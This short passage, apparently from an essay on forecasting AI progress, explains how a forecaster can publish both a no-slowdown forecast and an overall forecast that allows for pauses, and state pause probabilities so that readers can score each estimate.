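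A forecaster who assumes no slowdown can also publish a second forecast that allows for pauses. For example, she might give a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2028 with no slowdown and a 35% chance overall. Readers can score the 35% whatever the companies do. If she also explains the difference by stating how likely she thinks pauses are and how long they would delay the milestone, readers can later check those estimates too.
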